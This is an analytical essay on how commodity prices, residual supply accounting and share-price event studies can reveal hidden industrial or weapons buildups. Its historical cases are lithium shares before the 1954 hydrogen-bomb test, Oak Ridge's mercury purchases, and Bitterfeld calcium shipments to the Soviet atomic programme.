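# Commodity prices, shipping data and financial flows as signals of hidden industrial buildup

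## How hidden demand affects prices, shipments and money

A hidden buildup is an expansion of industrial or military capacity whose owner, usually a government but sometimes a company, conceals its existence, size or purpose. Past examples include nuclear weapons plants, rearmament programmes and strategic stockpiles, and undeclared data centres that train artificial intelligence could be a new one. The builder can guard the site and swear the staff to silence, but the project still needs metal, electricity, transport and money, much of which comes from people who are not in on the secret. Intelligence agencies, economists and commodity traders have therefore tried to infer such projects from market and trade data.

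An owner may hide a facility's existence, only its scale, or only its purpose. China is known to store crude oil, for example, but *Where are the oil barrels?*, a Reuters column (Bousso, 2025), notes that Beijing discloses neither its storage capacity nor the changes in its stocks. Purpose can be hidden even when output is reported accurately. A plant that makes nitrogen compounds can supply farmers or munitions factories, and its owner may report the correct tonnage but mention only the fertiliser.

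### Four kinds of signal

Hidden demand affects commodity prices because a secret buyer competes with open buyers for the same supply, whether or not the seller knows about the project.

Hidden demand affects physical flows (output, cargoes, electricity use and stocks) because material does not vanish. A tonne that enters a country and does not leave must be in use or in storage. A government that owns its mines can keep its purchases off the open market and so avoid moving the price, but it still has to ship the ore.

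A large secret order raises the supplier's expected profit, so its share price can rise before any delivery if people who know about the order buy the shares. Researchers look for this with an event study, which tests whether a share's return around a date differs from the return expected from the wider market's movement.

Credit and payments change because contractors and workers want to be paid. A state can use off-budget finance, paying through companies or banks to keep the spending out of the public budget, but somebody then holds a growing debt.

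### The price rule

The size of the price signal depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Suppose a new buyer wants an amount equal to a share *d* of the market, and the price rises by *p* percent in response. Producers then supply *e*ₛ × *p* percent more, where *e*ₛ is the elasticity of supply. Existing buyers take *e*d × *p* percent less, where *e*d is the elasticity of demand with its minus sign dropped. The new buyer's purchases must come from those two sources together, so

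*d* = (*e*ₛ + *e*d) × *p*, and therefore *p* = *d* / (*e*ₛ + *e*d).

If a secret programme adds 1% to demand and the elasticities of supply and demand, in absolute value, sum to 0.3, the price rises by about 3.3% (1 / 0.3). If the supply elasticity is 0.2, two thirds of the programme's material comes from extra output and one third from other buyers purchasing less. The formula is an approximation for modest changes, and it assumes that nobody fixes the price or meets the demand from stocks.

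Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, state the same rule and estimate its terms for maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide about 75% of the calories people eat. Their estimates are 0.11 for the supply elasticity and 0.05 for the demand elasticity (ignoring its sign), so each extra 1% of demand raises the price by about 6%. A secret buyer would have the same effect on prices as a public policy that diverted the same amount, such as the US ethanol mandate, which turns roughly 5% of the world's staple calories into fuel. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, calculated that the mandate raises world food prices by about 30%, or 20% if a third of the calories returns as animal feed.

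To detect a buildup, an analyst has to estimate the quantity of hidden demand from the price rise, and uncertainty about elasticities makes that estimate unreliable. A 10% price rise fits a hidden buyer with 1% of the market if the combined elasticity of supply and demand is 0.1, and one with 6% if it is 0.6. Even for staple foods, where the data are good, the statistical models in Berry and colleagues' paper imply that a 5% shift in demand raises prices by anywhere from 29% to 39%.

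Elasticities also grow with time, so the price effect fades, though oil shows how slowly this can start. The war that began on 28 February 2026 with the US and Israeli attack on Iran removed about 15% of world oil supply, and the rule treats a loss of supply like an addition to demand. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, report that the main US oil price rose from an average of $61 a barrel to a peak of $115. Those figures imply a combined elasticity of a little under 0.2. American shale producers contributed almost none of it, although many economists had expected them to respond fastest. In March their output rose by 0.75% while the price rose by about 42%, a supply elasticity of 0.02. Finding a rig and preparing the site takes a month or two, and the median shale well starts producing 5.7 months after the rig arrives.

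Producers also had little reason to drill new wells quickly. At the end of March, oil for delivery in 2027 still cost close to the pre-war price of $67, so a company that started a new well could expect to sell most of its oil after the spike was over. Similarly, producers who do not know that a secret programme will keep buying for years may think the higher price is temporary and not add capacity, which keeps the price high for longer.

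New mines take even longer, up to 10 to 20 years from discovery to production, according to *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply* (Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues, 2025). Existing mines can raise output somewhat in the meantime. *Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2022) estimates how much production of each of four metals rises after a 10% price increase caused by demand for that metal alone, using price and output records that go back to 1879 for copper. The last two columns of the table below apply the price rule to these estimates, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.1.

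| Metal | Extra output, same year | Extra output after 20 years | Price effect of 1% extra demand, same year | Price effect after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4.0% | 8.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Nickel | 7.0% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Cobalt | 3.3% | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Lithium | 12.5% | 20.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

By these estimates, a secret buyer of cobalt would move the price three times as much as a secret buyer of lithium with the same share of the market. The lithium and cobalt estimates are less certain than the others, since neither metal traded on a public exchange until the 2010s. Vertier and colleagues studied 318 mines in 43 countries and found an average supply elasticity of about 0.5 over five years, with a weaker response where a few mines dominate world output. They also found that output of a by-product depends more on the price of the mine's main metal than on its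 own price. A hidden buyer of a by-product metal therefore cannot bring out much new supply by paying more, so its buying mainly raises the price.

### The residual method

Once new supply arrives, the price may be back near its old level, and the trace of the buildup is then in the quantities. The residual method looks for it there, by subtracting all known uses from total supply and treating the remainder as hidden use:

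hidden use = production + imports − exports − known uses − recorded additions to stocks.

Suppose a country produces 1,000 tonnes of a metal, imports 500, exports 300, uses 1,150 in ways the analyst can identify and adds 20 to recorded stocks. That leaves 30 tonnes unexplained, which might be going to a secret plant. But if the analyst has underestimated the known uses by only 3%, the true remainder is below zero and there is no unexplained metal to suggest a plant. The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, and an error in any of them changes it by the same number of tonnes.

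Official statistics can also count stockpiling as consumption. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, defines American consumption of the metal as mine output plus recycled metal plus imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks. Since 2023 the Survey has left out government stocks because the figures are no longer available, so any tungsten the government buys for its own reserve now counts as consumption. The official stockpile plan for fiscal 2025 allowed the government to buy up to 2,041 tonnes, compared with imports of about 11,700 tonnes in 2025. The government did not release a plan for 2026.

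Oil data give the best measure of how large a gap can be when nobody is hiding anything. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compares domestic production plus imports with refinery use, exports and stock changes, and publishes the difference as an "adjustment". According to EIA's *Crude oil adjustment balances independently developed supply and disposition components* (2015), the difference was typically below 2% of refineries' crude intake. EIA (2023) reported that it averaged 786,000 barrels a day in 2022, the most since the series began in 1973, and Kitco (2023) reported a weekly figure of about 2.27 million barrels a day early the next year. Much of the gap arose because companies were blending natural gasoline and other light liquids into crude, while EIA counted those liquids as already consumed. EIA also missed some condensate, a light oil that forms in gas pipelines. It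 estimated that correcting both faults would have cut the 2022 figure by about 500,000 barrels a day, leaving nearly 300,000 unexplained.

The American accounts showed more oil used than supplied, whereas a hidden consumer would cause the opposite error. One taking 300,000 barrels a day would have made the mismatch smaller. A small mismatch is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, because opposite errors may have cancelled out.

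### Anomaly and attribution

An anomaly is a price, shipment or payment that known causes do not explain. Attribution means working out which project caused it and whose project it is. A large price movement is not necessarily an anomaly. Saloum records that the price of tungsten concentrate in Rotterdam rose from $266 to $551 per unit during 2025, and attributes the rise to American tariffs and Chinese export controls. A secret buyer in that market would have been very hard to detect.

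A price rise can show that a material has become scarcer without showing why. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) asked readers to imagine that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of tin disappears. The price rises in either case, and users economise without needing to know which happened. Hayek admired the system because it could redirect tens of thousands of people "without more than perhaps a handful of people knowing the cause". This also makes a hidden buildup hard to identify from prices alone, since a loss of supply can produce the same rise.

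Oil data from 2025 contain an anomaly whose cause is unclear. Bousso reports that the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, could not account for 1.47 million barrels a day in its world balance for August, up from 850,000 in July. The agency attributed the gap to late or missing data from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Bousso suspected sanctioned cargoes on tankers that switch off their transponders, together with Chinese stockpiling beyond what satellites had detected. All three explanations fit the number, but they have very different implications.

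Statistical models can partly narrow down the cause of a price rise. In an earlier draft of their metals study, Boer and colleagues (2021) added an unrelated commodity to their model to separate a general boom from demand for one metal. A booming world economy raises the prices of both lithium and cotton, whereas a rush for batteries raises the price of lithium and at first leaves cotton unchanged. A secret lithium programme would produce the same pattern as a rush for batteries, so the method could not tell them apart. That would take other evidence, such as the grade of material ordered or the destination of the cargo.

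Comparing cases requires three dates: when the buildup began, when an anomaly first appeared, and when someone correctly attributed it to the buildup. The detection lag is the time from the first date to the second or, where stated, to the third. All three dates are uncertain. A government may decide on a programme years before it places an order that could disturb a market. An anomaly may exist in the underlying figures for months before a statistical office publishes them. A correct reading is easy to find in hindsight among many wrong ones, so it counts for more if its author committed to it at the time.

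The mismatch in the EIA's crude oil data gives a rough idea of the interval between the last two dates when conditions are good, since the agency surveys companies directly and faced no attempt at deception. The mismatch grew particularly after the United States lifted its restrictions on oil exports at the end of 2015, and the EIA published its explanation in March 2023, more than seven years later.

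### Secret information in market prices

Share and futures markets offer a possible short cut, because somebody who already knows the cause may trade on it. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), worked out how far such knowledge spreads. In their model traders can buy an asset whose return is the sum of two parts: θ, which a trader can learn by paying a cost *c*, and a part nobody can foresee. Traders who learn that θ is high buy, and their buying raises the price. The rest see only the price. They know that informed buying pushes it up, but so does an ordinary shortfall in the number of shares on offer, and they cannot observe that either. What they can extract from the price amounts to

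*w* = θ − (*aσ*² / *λ*) × (*x* − average *x*),

where *x* is the supply of the asset, *λ* the fraction of traders who are informed, *a* their aversion to risk and *σ*² the variance of the unforeseeable part. The second term is noise. It shrinks as more traders learn the secret, and as those who know it trade more boldly.

A price that revealed all information could not last. No one would pay for information available free from the price, but once everyone stopped paying, the price would contain none, so buying information would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices in a working market must be uninformative enough to reward those who gather information. If information costs too much, no one gathers it, and the price carries no information about θ, the part of the return that traders can learn. In their model, this happens when *e*^(2*ac*) is at least 1 + *n*,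 where *a* is traders' risk aversion, *c* is the cost of information, and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of the part they cannot learn.

Secrecy laws raise the cost of getting information and trading on it. An engineer at a supplier may learn of a secret contract for free but risks dismissal or prison by trading on it, while an outsider has to reconstruct the contract from scraps. Noise also matters more here than in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, where extra noise leaves the price just as informative because it draws more traders into paying for information. When a secret is well kept, few people can buy the information at any price, so extra noise makes the price less informative.

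The ratio *n* makes secrecy harder when the contractor is a small specialist firm. A contract that could double the firm's profits accounts for much of the uncertainty about its shares, so it is worth real effort to discover. The same contract would barely change the value of a conglomerate's stock if the conglomerate had dozens of product lines.

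## Lithium shares and the hydrogen bomb, 1953–54

In the winter of 1953–54 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out a secret ingredient of the American hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and described the episode decades later in an essay and an interview. Newhard (2014) quotes both accounts in *The stock market speaks* and reconstructs the share prices from old newspapers.

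RAND's economists knew that the government was developing the hydrogen bomb, but the physicists would not tell them which metal it depended on. One of the economists, Armen Alchian, had heard that it might be lithium, beryllium, thorium or thallium. In about ten minutes at the RAND library, he found the firms that produced each metal in a Commerce Department yearbook. He then telephoned a stockbroker for their recent share prices. Most had barely moved, but the price of Lithium Corporation of America had climbed steeply. Alchian circulated a memorandum inside RAND titled "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND told him to suppress it. The memorandum is now lost, but the episode made Alchian's reputation among RAND's engineers.

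The new bomb fuel did contain lithium. A hydrogen bomb fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The first American device, tested in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, which had to be kept several hundred degrees below zero. Lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, is solid at room temperature, and neutrons inside the exploding bomb turn some of its lithium into tritium. These properties made it possible to build a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. The first American test of this fuel, Castle Bravo, was in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons, while its designers had expected 6.

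### How an event study works

Alchian compared the prices by eye. An event study makes the same comparison but also estimates how large a rise could be due to chance. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) applies this method to Alchian's case.

The analyst first chooses an event window, the period in which the secret may have been leaking. Struby uses August to December 1953, when Alchian remembered the shares rising. The estimation window, January to July 1953, shows how each share normally behaves.

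Like Newhard, Struby uses one producer for each metal: Lithium Corporation of America, Beryllium Corporation, Metal Hydrides for thorium, and American Smelting and Refining for thallium. Newhard left out Westinghouse, which also produced thorium, because it was too large and diversified for a thorium contract to affect its shares much. Beryllium Corporation split its stock in 1953, which halved its share price overnight without any loss to shareholders, so Struby drops that observation.

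The estimation window then gives a prediction for each share. The simplest prediction is the share's average return. A common alternative, the market model, allows for movements in the market as a whole:

predicted return = *α* + *β* × market return.

Here *β* measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and *α* is its average return when the market is flat. For Lithium Corp., Struby's weekly data give an *α* of −0.48% and a *β* of 1.16. In a week when the Dow Jones Industrial Average rises by 1%, the model predicts that the shares will gain 0.68%. If they actually gain 10%, the abnormal return is the difference, 9.32%.

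Finally, the analyst adds up the abnormal returns over the event window and asks whether chance could explain the total. If the weekly errors are independent, the test statistic is

*t* = cumulative abnormal return / (*σ* × √*L*),

where *σ* is the typical size of the model's weekly error and *L* the number of weeks. A value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. For Lithium Corp. *σ* is about 4.4 percentage points. An abnormal return in a single week must therefore exceed roughly 9% to be significant, while a total built up over 16 weeks must exceed roughly 35%. A secret that leaks slowly has to move the price much further than one that comes out all at once.

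Struby finds that Lithium Corp.'s cumulative abnormal return, measured against the average return, was significant from mid-November to mid-December 1953, except for a dip at the end of November.

### Newhard's prices

The table below shows Newhard's prices at the start of 1954, on the last trading day before the Castle Bravo test, and at the end of the year.

| Company (metal) | 31 Dec 1953 | 26 Feb 1954 | 30 Dec 1954 | Change before the test | Change over the year |
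|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. (lithium) | $5.125 | $8.875 | $28.75 | +73% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. (beryllium) | $24.75 | $27.25 | $40.50 | +10% | +64% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | $28.00 | $28.625 | $45.00 | +2% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | $14.50 | $12.75 | $23.50 | −12% | +62% |
| Dow Jones average | 280.90 | 294.54 | 401.97 | +5% | +43% |

All four companies outperformed the Dow over the year, but only Lithium Corp. had risen sharply before the test. It was also a small specialist, and such companies make secrecy difficult. Its reported earnings imply about 435,000 shares, so its market value at the end of 1953 was little more than $2 million.

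After the test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced only that it had detonated an "atomic device", and the share price dipped to $8.75 on 3 March. It reached $10 on 8 March, when journalists still believed the first hydrogen bomb of the series was yet to come. On 14 March the *New York Times* reported that the earlier explosion had been a hydrogen bomb, and by 23 March the shares stood at $13.125, up 48% since the test.

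### Problems with the story

Alchian's figures do not match the prices in the newspapers. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. Newhard found a low of $3.50 in mid-September and a price of $5.125 at the end of the year. The shares did not pass $13 until March 1954, after the test. Alchian was writing more than 40 years later and may have combined the two rises in his memory. By the start of January, when he remembered writing the memorandum, the shares had gained 46% from their September low, far less than the at least fourfold rise in his account, and were slightly below their price a year earlier.

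The press had also already linked lithium to the hydrogen bomb. The September 1952 issue of *Popular Science* called it "the H Bomb metal", mainly because it could be used to make tritium, and speculated that it might go into the bomb itself. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new top-secret bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, and listed Lithium Corp. among the metal's producers. The company's shares rose 49% that month, and some of the rise may have followed the article. Alchian was also choosing among only four metals, so he had a one-in-four chance of being right without any evidence.

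The company had ordinary reasons to be worth more. On 30 November 1953 it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier. Makers of grease and ceramics were buying more lithium, and suppliers could not keep up. Struby notes that the abnormal returns began shortly before the earnings report, so people who knew the company's results may have been trading on those rather than on knowledge of the bomb. A comparison with Foote Mineral, another listed lithium producer, would have been a useful check, because news about lithium in bombs should have lifted both shares. Newhard left Foote out because it had so far made only lithium carbonate. But Foote's sales vice president encouraged speculation in April 1954, when he said that the firm was best placed to supply any lithium the government wanted and added, "You can draw any conclusion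 you wish from that".

The statistical evidence depends on the choice of model and estimation period. When Struby replaces the average return with the market model, only one week remains significant in the weekly data, although the daily data still show a significant rise through much of late November and early December. If the estimation window ends in June instead of July, the weekly result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The result changes most when data from April to December 1954 are included in the estimate of normal returns. Lithium Corp.'s returns then look unremarkable until the end of March 1954, after the bomb test. The shares gained an average of 2.75% a week in those later months, which raises the estimate of normal returns. Struby points out that this boom may itself be an effect of the bomb, in which case the extra data hide the effect the analysis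 is meant to detect.

Comparing four companies also increases the risk of a false alarm. If the four shares move independently, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck is about 19%.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the legend makes. Shares in a lithium producer rose unusually before the test, and someone with a short list of candidate metals could reasonably have used the rise to choose among them. Without that list, the rise would have been one of many in a strong market.

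### The detection lag

On 17 June 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to produce lithium for possible use in the bomb. The detection lag from then to mid-November 1953 was 29 months. Alchian's attribution came about two months later, six or seven weeks before the test.

The lag looks shorter if it is measured from when the programme reached an industrial scale. The designers of the 1952 device chose pure deuterium over lithium because it made the physics easier to interpret. By August 1953, Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, was actively preparing a lithium-fuelled test. Bomb makers also wanted lithium enriched in lithium-6, the rarer of the metal's two natural isotopes. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex* (2019), the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began separating lithium isotopes for hydrogen bombs in 1953. The shares reacted less than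 a year after that.

The attribution still came well before the weapon was available in large numbers. Newhard reports that the MK-21, the bomb developed from the Bravo device, was in mass production by December 1955, nearly two years after Alchian wrote his memorandum.

Lithium's own price gave no sign of the buildup. Nobody quoted it regularly, and annual figures from the US Geological Survey show the metal's value falling from $2,380 a tonne in 1952 to $1,870 in 1953, the year Oak Ridge began its separation work. American output rose from 505 to 821 tonnes as producers opened new mines and plants. This fits Boer and colleagues' finding that lithium output responds strongly to demand, which keeps the price effect small. An analyst could not have used the residual method either, because the government published no figures for lithium consumption.

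### Other secrets in share prices

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the financial wires reported it eight minutes later. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) compares how shares in the shuttle's four main contractors, Rockwell, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Morton Thiokol, moved that day with how they had moved over the previous three months. All four fell at first. Sell orders for Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, were so heavy that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. Its shares ended the day down 11.9%, more than six standard deviations below their average daily return, while the other three lost between 2.1% and 3.3%.

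The public learned of the probable cause two weeks later, when the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the rubber seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold. A presidential commission confirmed it in June. Morton Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value on the first day, which was also close to Maloney and Mulherin's estimate of what the accident eventually cost the company. They could not work out who had brought the information to the market, although engineers at the company and at NASA had known about the seals for at least a year. At the time, only one newspaper, the *Chicago Sun Times*, reported how differently the four shares had behaved.

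*Challenger* was an easier case than a hidden buildup, since everyone knew the minute of the accident and the four possible culprits. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied secrets that had no public date. They used declassified records to find when American officials had secretly authorised coups against foreign governments, then examined the shares of companies that stood to regain property those governments had nationalised. Over the four days after an authorisation, the most exposed companies gained an average of 9% more than expected, and 13% over 16 days. The authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves. Operations against Cuba, which were badly run and widely reported, had no such effect. These results are stronger evidence than the lithium story because they cover several secret decisions with documented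 dates. But finding the abnormal returns required those dates, which the government released only decades later. A trader who saw the rises at the time would have had to guess the cause.

*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) uses a method that doesn't require the dates of secret events. It tracks arms makers' share prices around public events that suddenly increased or reduced conflict in a country under an arms embargo. More fighting should not help a company that obeys the embargo, and may hurt it by delaying the return of legal sales. A company smuggling weapons should gain, because its customers will want more of them. The study found no significant effect across all companies, but it found a large positive reaction among those based in countries with more corruption and less openness about the arms trade, where the legal and reputational consequences of smuggling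 are probably milder. An analyst looking for a hidden buildup could use the same design. If a public event makes a suspected programme more urgent, shares in its secret suppliers should gain more than shares in similar firms.

These studies show that share prices can help to identify who gains or loses from a secret. They say much less about its size. When traders learn of a possible order, a company's value should rise by roughly

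change in value = change in probability × size of order × profit margin.

A $1 million rise in a small company's value could mean that investors have become certain of a $10 million order with a 10% margin, or that they see a one-in-five chance of a $50 million order with the same margin. Lithium Corp.'s sales grew from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956, but nobody could have calculated from the share price how much of that growth would come from greases and how much from bombs.

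### Oak Ridge's mercury

The quantity of mercury used was a better guide to the scale of the work. Oak Ridge used mercury to separate the lithium isotopes, and the U.S. Department of Energy says the process needed millions of pounds of it. Mercury had a published price and a small world market, so the government bought it confidentially, because an order of that size could disturb the market if sellers heard of it.

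According to the United States Tariff Commission's *Mercury (Quicksilver)* (1962), the board that managed the national stockpile told Congress early in 1953 that buying mercury was no longer of the highest urgency. At about the same time, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, began buying foreign mercury for the Atomic Energy Commission. The government also bartered surplus crops for mercury, and those deliveries doubled from 26,302 flasks (of 76 pounds each) in 1953 to 52,973 in 1954.

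The price of mercury hardly reacted to Oak Ridge's purchases for about a year. It had been around $200 a flask since 1951 and was $187 in January 1954. It then rose to $220 in April and $325 in October, 74% above January. The Tariff Commission attributes the shortage to heavy buying by the American government and by France, Germany and Britain, whose combined imports of Spanish and Italian mercury nearly doubled in 1954. Oak Ridge's purchases therefore probably contributed to the rise, but the price alone doesn't show by how much.

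The higher price also interfered with the programme. Some foreign suppliers broke their contracts with the government, and others were reluctant to sign new ones. On 30 June 1954 the purchasing agency reported that it needed at least 170,000 flasks of mercury as quickly as possible. The world's mines produced 107,000 flasks in 1948 and 246,000 in 1958. On 9 July the agency offered to buy up to 200,000 flasks from American and Mexican mines at a guaranteed $225 each, to encourage them to expand. The offer made it public that the government wanted a great deal of mercury, but not what it was for.

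The Tariff Commission later made a residual calculation for mercury. It estimated that American mines, recycling and imports had supplied about 1.5 million flasks between 1941 and 1961, while industry and exports had taken just under 1.05 million. Private stocks had hardly changed, so more than 455,000 flasks were left over. The government still held 147,000 of these at the end of 1961. The other 308,000 or so, about 23 million pounds, had gone to the Atomic Energy Commission, military contractors and wartime allies. That figure includes mercury supplied during the Second World War, so it is only an upper limit for Oak Ridge. In 1962, nine years after the plant began separating lithium, the Tariff Commission still wrote only that the Atomic Energy Commission had received large quantities of mercury "for undisclosed purposes".

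## Calcium shipments, electric power and the Soviet atomic programme, 1946–59

Pure calcium metal has far fewer uses than the mercury missing from the American accounts, and in December 1946 it became an early lead on the Soviet atomic programme. A chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied eastern Germany, came forward in Berlin and said that his plant, formerly owned by the chemicals company I. G. Farben, had just started making 500 kg of metallic calcium a day. Lorries took the boxes to Berlin every afternoon, labelled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. The engineer wrongly thought that calcium served as a slowing agent in the production of atomic explosive, but analysts in Washington already knew what the metal was for. One of them, Henry Lowenhaupt, describes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how they followed the calcium for the next four years.

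The Soviet Union needed uranium metal to fuel a reactor that could make plutonium for a bomb. Refineries turn uranium ore into compounds such as uranium fluoride, and heating the fluoride with calcium frees the metal, because fluorine binds more strongly to calcium:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂.

During the war the Berlin company Auergesellschaft had made Germany's uranium metal by a similar reaction that used uranium oxide instead of the fluoride. Nikolaus Riehl, who led its research team, had since gone to the Soviet Union with his colleagues to make uranium there.

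The equation requires two calcium atoms, weighing 80 units, for each uranium atom, weighing 238, so a tonne of calcium yields at most about 3 tonnes of uranium. Bitterfeld's 500 kg a day could therefore yield at most about 1.5 tonnes of uranium a day. According to Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), the first Soviet production reactor held 120 to 130 tonnes of natural uranium. At the maximum yield, Bitterfeld would have made enough calcium for that load in less than three months.

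In practice some calcium goes to waste, but by mid-January 1947 the analysts also knew that Moscow wanted 30 tonnes a month, about twice what the engineer had reported. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, that was enough to make 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, about two thirds of the theoretical maximum. This would have supplied a full load for the reactor roughly every two months.

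### Ruling out ordinary uses

The analysts still had to rule out ordinary industrial uses for the calcium. They interviewed engineers who had left Bitterfeld and asked American manufacturers about their sales, while British intelligence surveyed users in Britain and on the continent. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tonnes a month of 95% pure calcium for Osram and Philips, which used it to remove traces of oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes. It had also made about 20 tonnes a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought calcium hydride to inflate balloons. In the United States, users outside the atomic programme consumed only three to five tonnes a year.

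The Soviet order was therefore not much heavier than Bitterfeld's wartime output of calcium and its alloys combined. The main difference was purity, since no German industry had needed calcium pure enough to require distillation. Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that a reactor needed it because boron and several other elements absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and impurities in the calcium can end up in the uranium. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. One of the Bitterfeld engineers later sold samples to American intelligence, and by late 1947 Spedding's analysis had shown that the distilled calcium met American atomic standards.

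### Following the boxes

Finding the destination was harder. Zaporozhe turned out to be receiving equipment from a magnesium plant, and other reports pointed to Leningrad, Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk. The best evidence was for Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. In October 1946 Riehl's former secretary had received a letter from him postmarked Elektrostal. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had gone there for a job interview, reported that Riehl was producing uranium on an industrial scale. British intelligence also learned that a ten-ton wagon of uranium ore left the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia for Elektrostal every ten days.

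An American source with access to Bitterfeld's records then supplied the paperwork for three wagons of calcium sent to Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Ore and calcium were going to the same town, where a known uranium specialist was working. A British agent inside the plant began providing monthly lists of shipments, box by box. The Soviet authorities renamed the plant's owner several times and changed the delivery addresses. By 1950 the only address on the boxes was a military postal number, which belonged to a labour battalion that moved cargo between German and Soviet trains at Frankfurt an der Oder, but the boxes still carried the same type of order number.

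Moscow had ordered Bitterfeld to expand output to 30 tonnes a month in April 1946. The engineer's report came eight months later, compared with a detection lag of 29 months for the lithium shares, and 32 months before the first Soviet test. The analysts learned about the shipments from defectors, informers and stolen documents, then used economic reasoning to interpret them. An outsider would probably have found no price or trade figure that showed the order, because the Soviet Union controlled the plant and took the calcium itself.

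### Why the calcium did not give a date

On 1 June 1947 Lowenhaupt's section reported that the calcium output seemed to indicate two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. The analysts set this conclusion aside because they did not believe that the Soviet Union had enough uranium ore for such a project. They estimated that it had 514 tonnes of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tonnes of uranium in reserves. They also concluded that the programme was going badly and could not produce a bomb before January 1950.

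Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the forecasts changed:

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | More likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–53 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | not given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | 1953 or later |
| 1 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. That was about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and nearly four years before its most probable one.

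Steury puts much of the blame on the ore estimates. The United States and Britain controlled almost all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. The analysts relied on geological surveys from before the war, and had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals by 1946. The calcium figures kept contradicting the surveys. By mid-1949 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had accumulated 680 tonnes of distilled calcium, enough for about 1,500 tonnes of uranium, but their ore estimate allowed for only 850 tonnes, or 1,320 at most.

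Calcium set only an upper limit on uranium production, so both estimates could have been right if the Soviet Union was stockpiling calcium. But a government short of uranium had little reason to order so much of a metal it needed only for making uranium. The analysts nevertheless gave more weight to the ore estimate and assumed a single large reactor. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris, because it did not occur to the analysts that Soviet planners might know their own ore supply better than foreign geologists. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been more comfortable with survey data than with reports from informers. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the agency had based its ore estimates entirely on geological reasoning.

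However, the ore estimate does not fully explain the error in the date. Uranium oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so the 514 tonnes of oxide that the analysts believed the Soviet Union already had contained about 440 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill the first production reactor three times. A shortage of ore would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could make over the following years, but it need not have delayed the first.

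The date depended more on when the analysts started counting. The first American reactor ran in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor like the one of 1942, and 31 months from then gives January 1950. The first Soviet research reactor had already started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later. The American pace from first reactor to first bomb was therefore almost exactly right, and the analysts' earliest date was wrong mainly because they had the wrong starting point. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, because Soviet scientists had help from espionage, published American reports and German specialists, and knew that a bomb could work. Those advantages may instead have helped them keep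 up with a richer country.

The calcium records contained a clue that a Soviet reactor was running by early 1947. In November 1946 Moscow sent Bitterfeld purity limits derived from theory, and in February 1947 it replaced them with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later concluded that the new limits reflected experience with the reactor that had started at Christmas. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the limits came from a smaller experiment that could not sustain a chain reaction.

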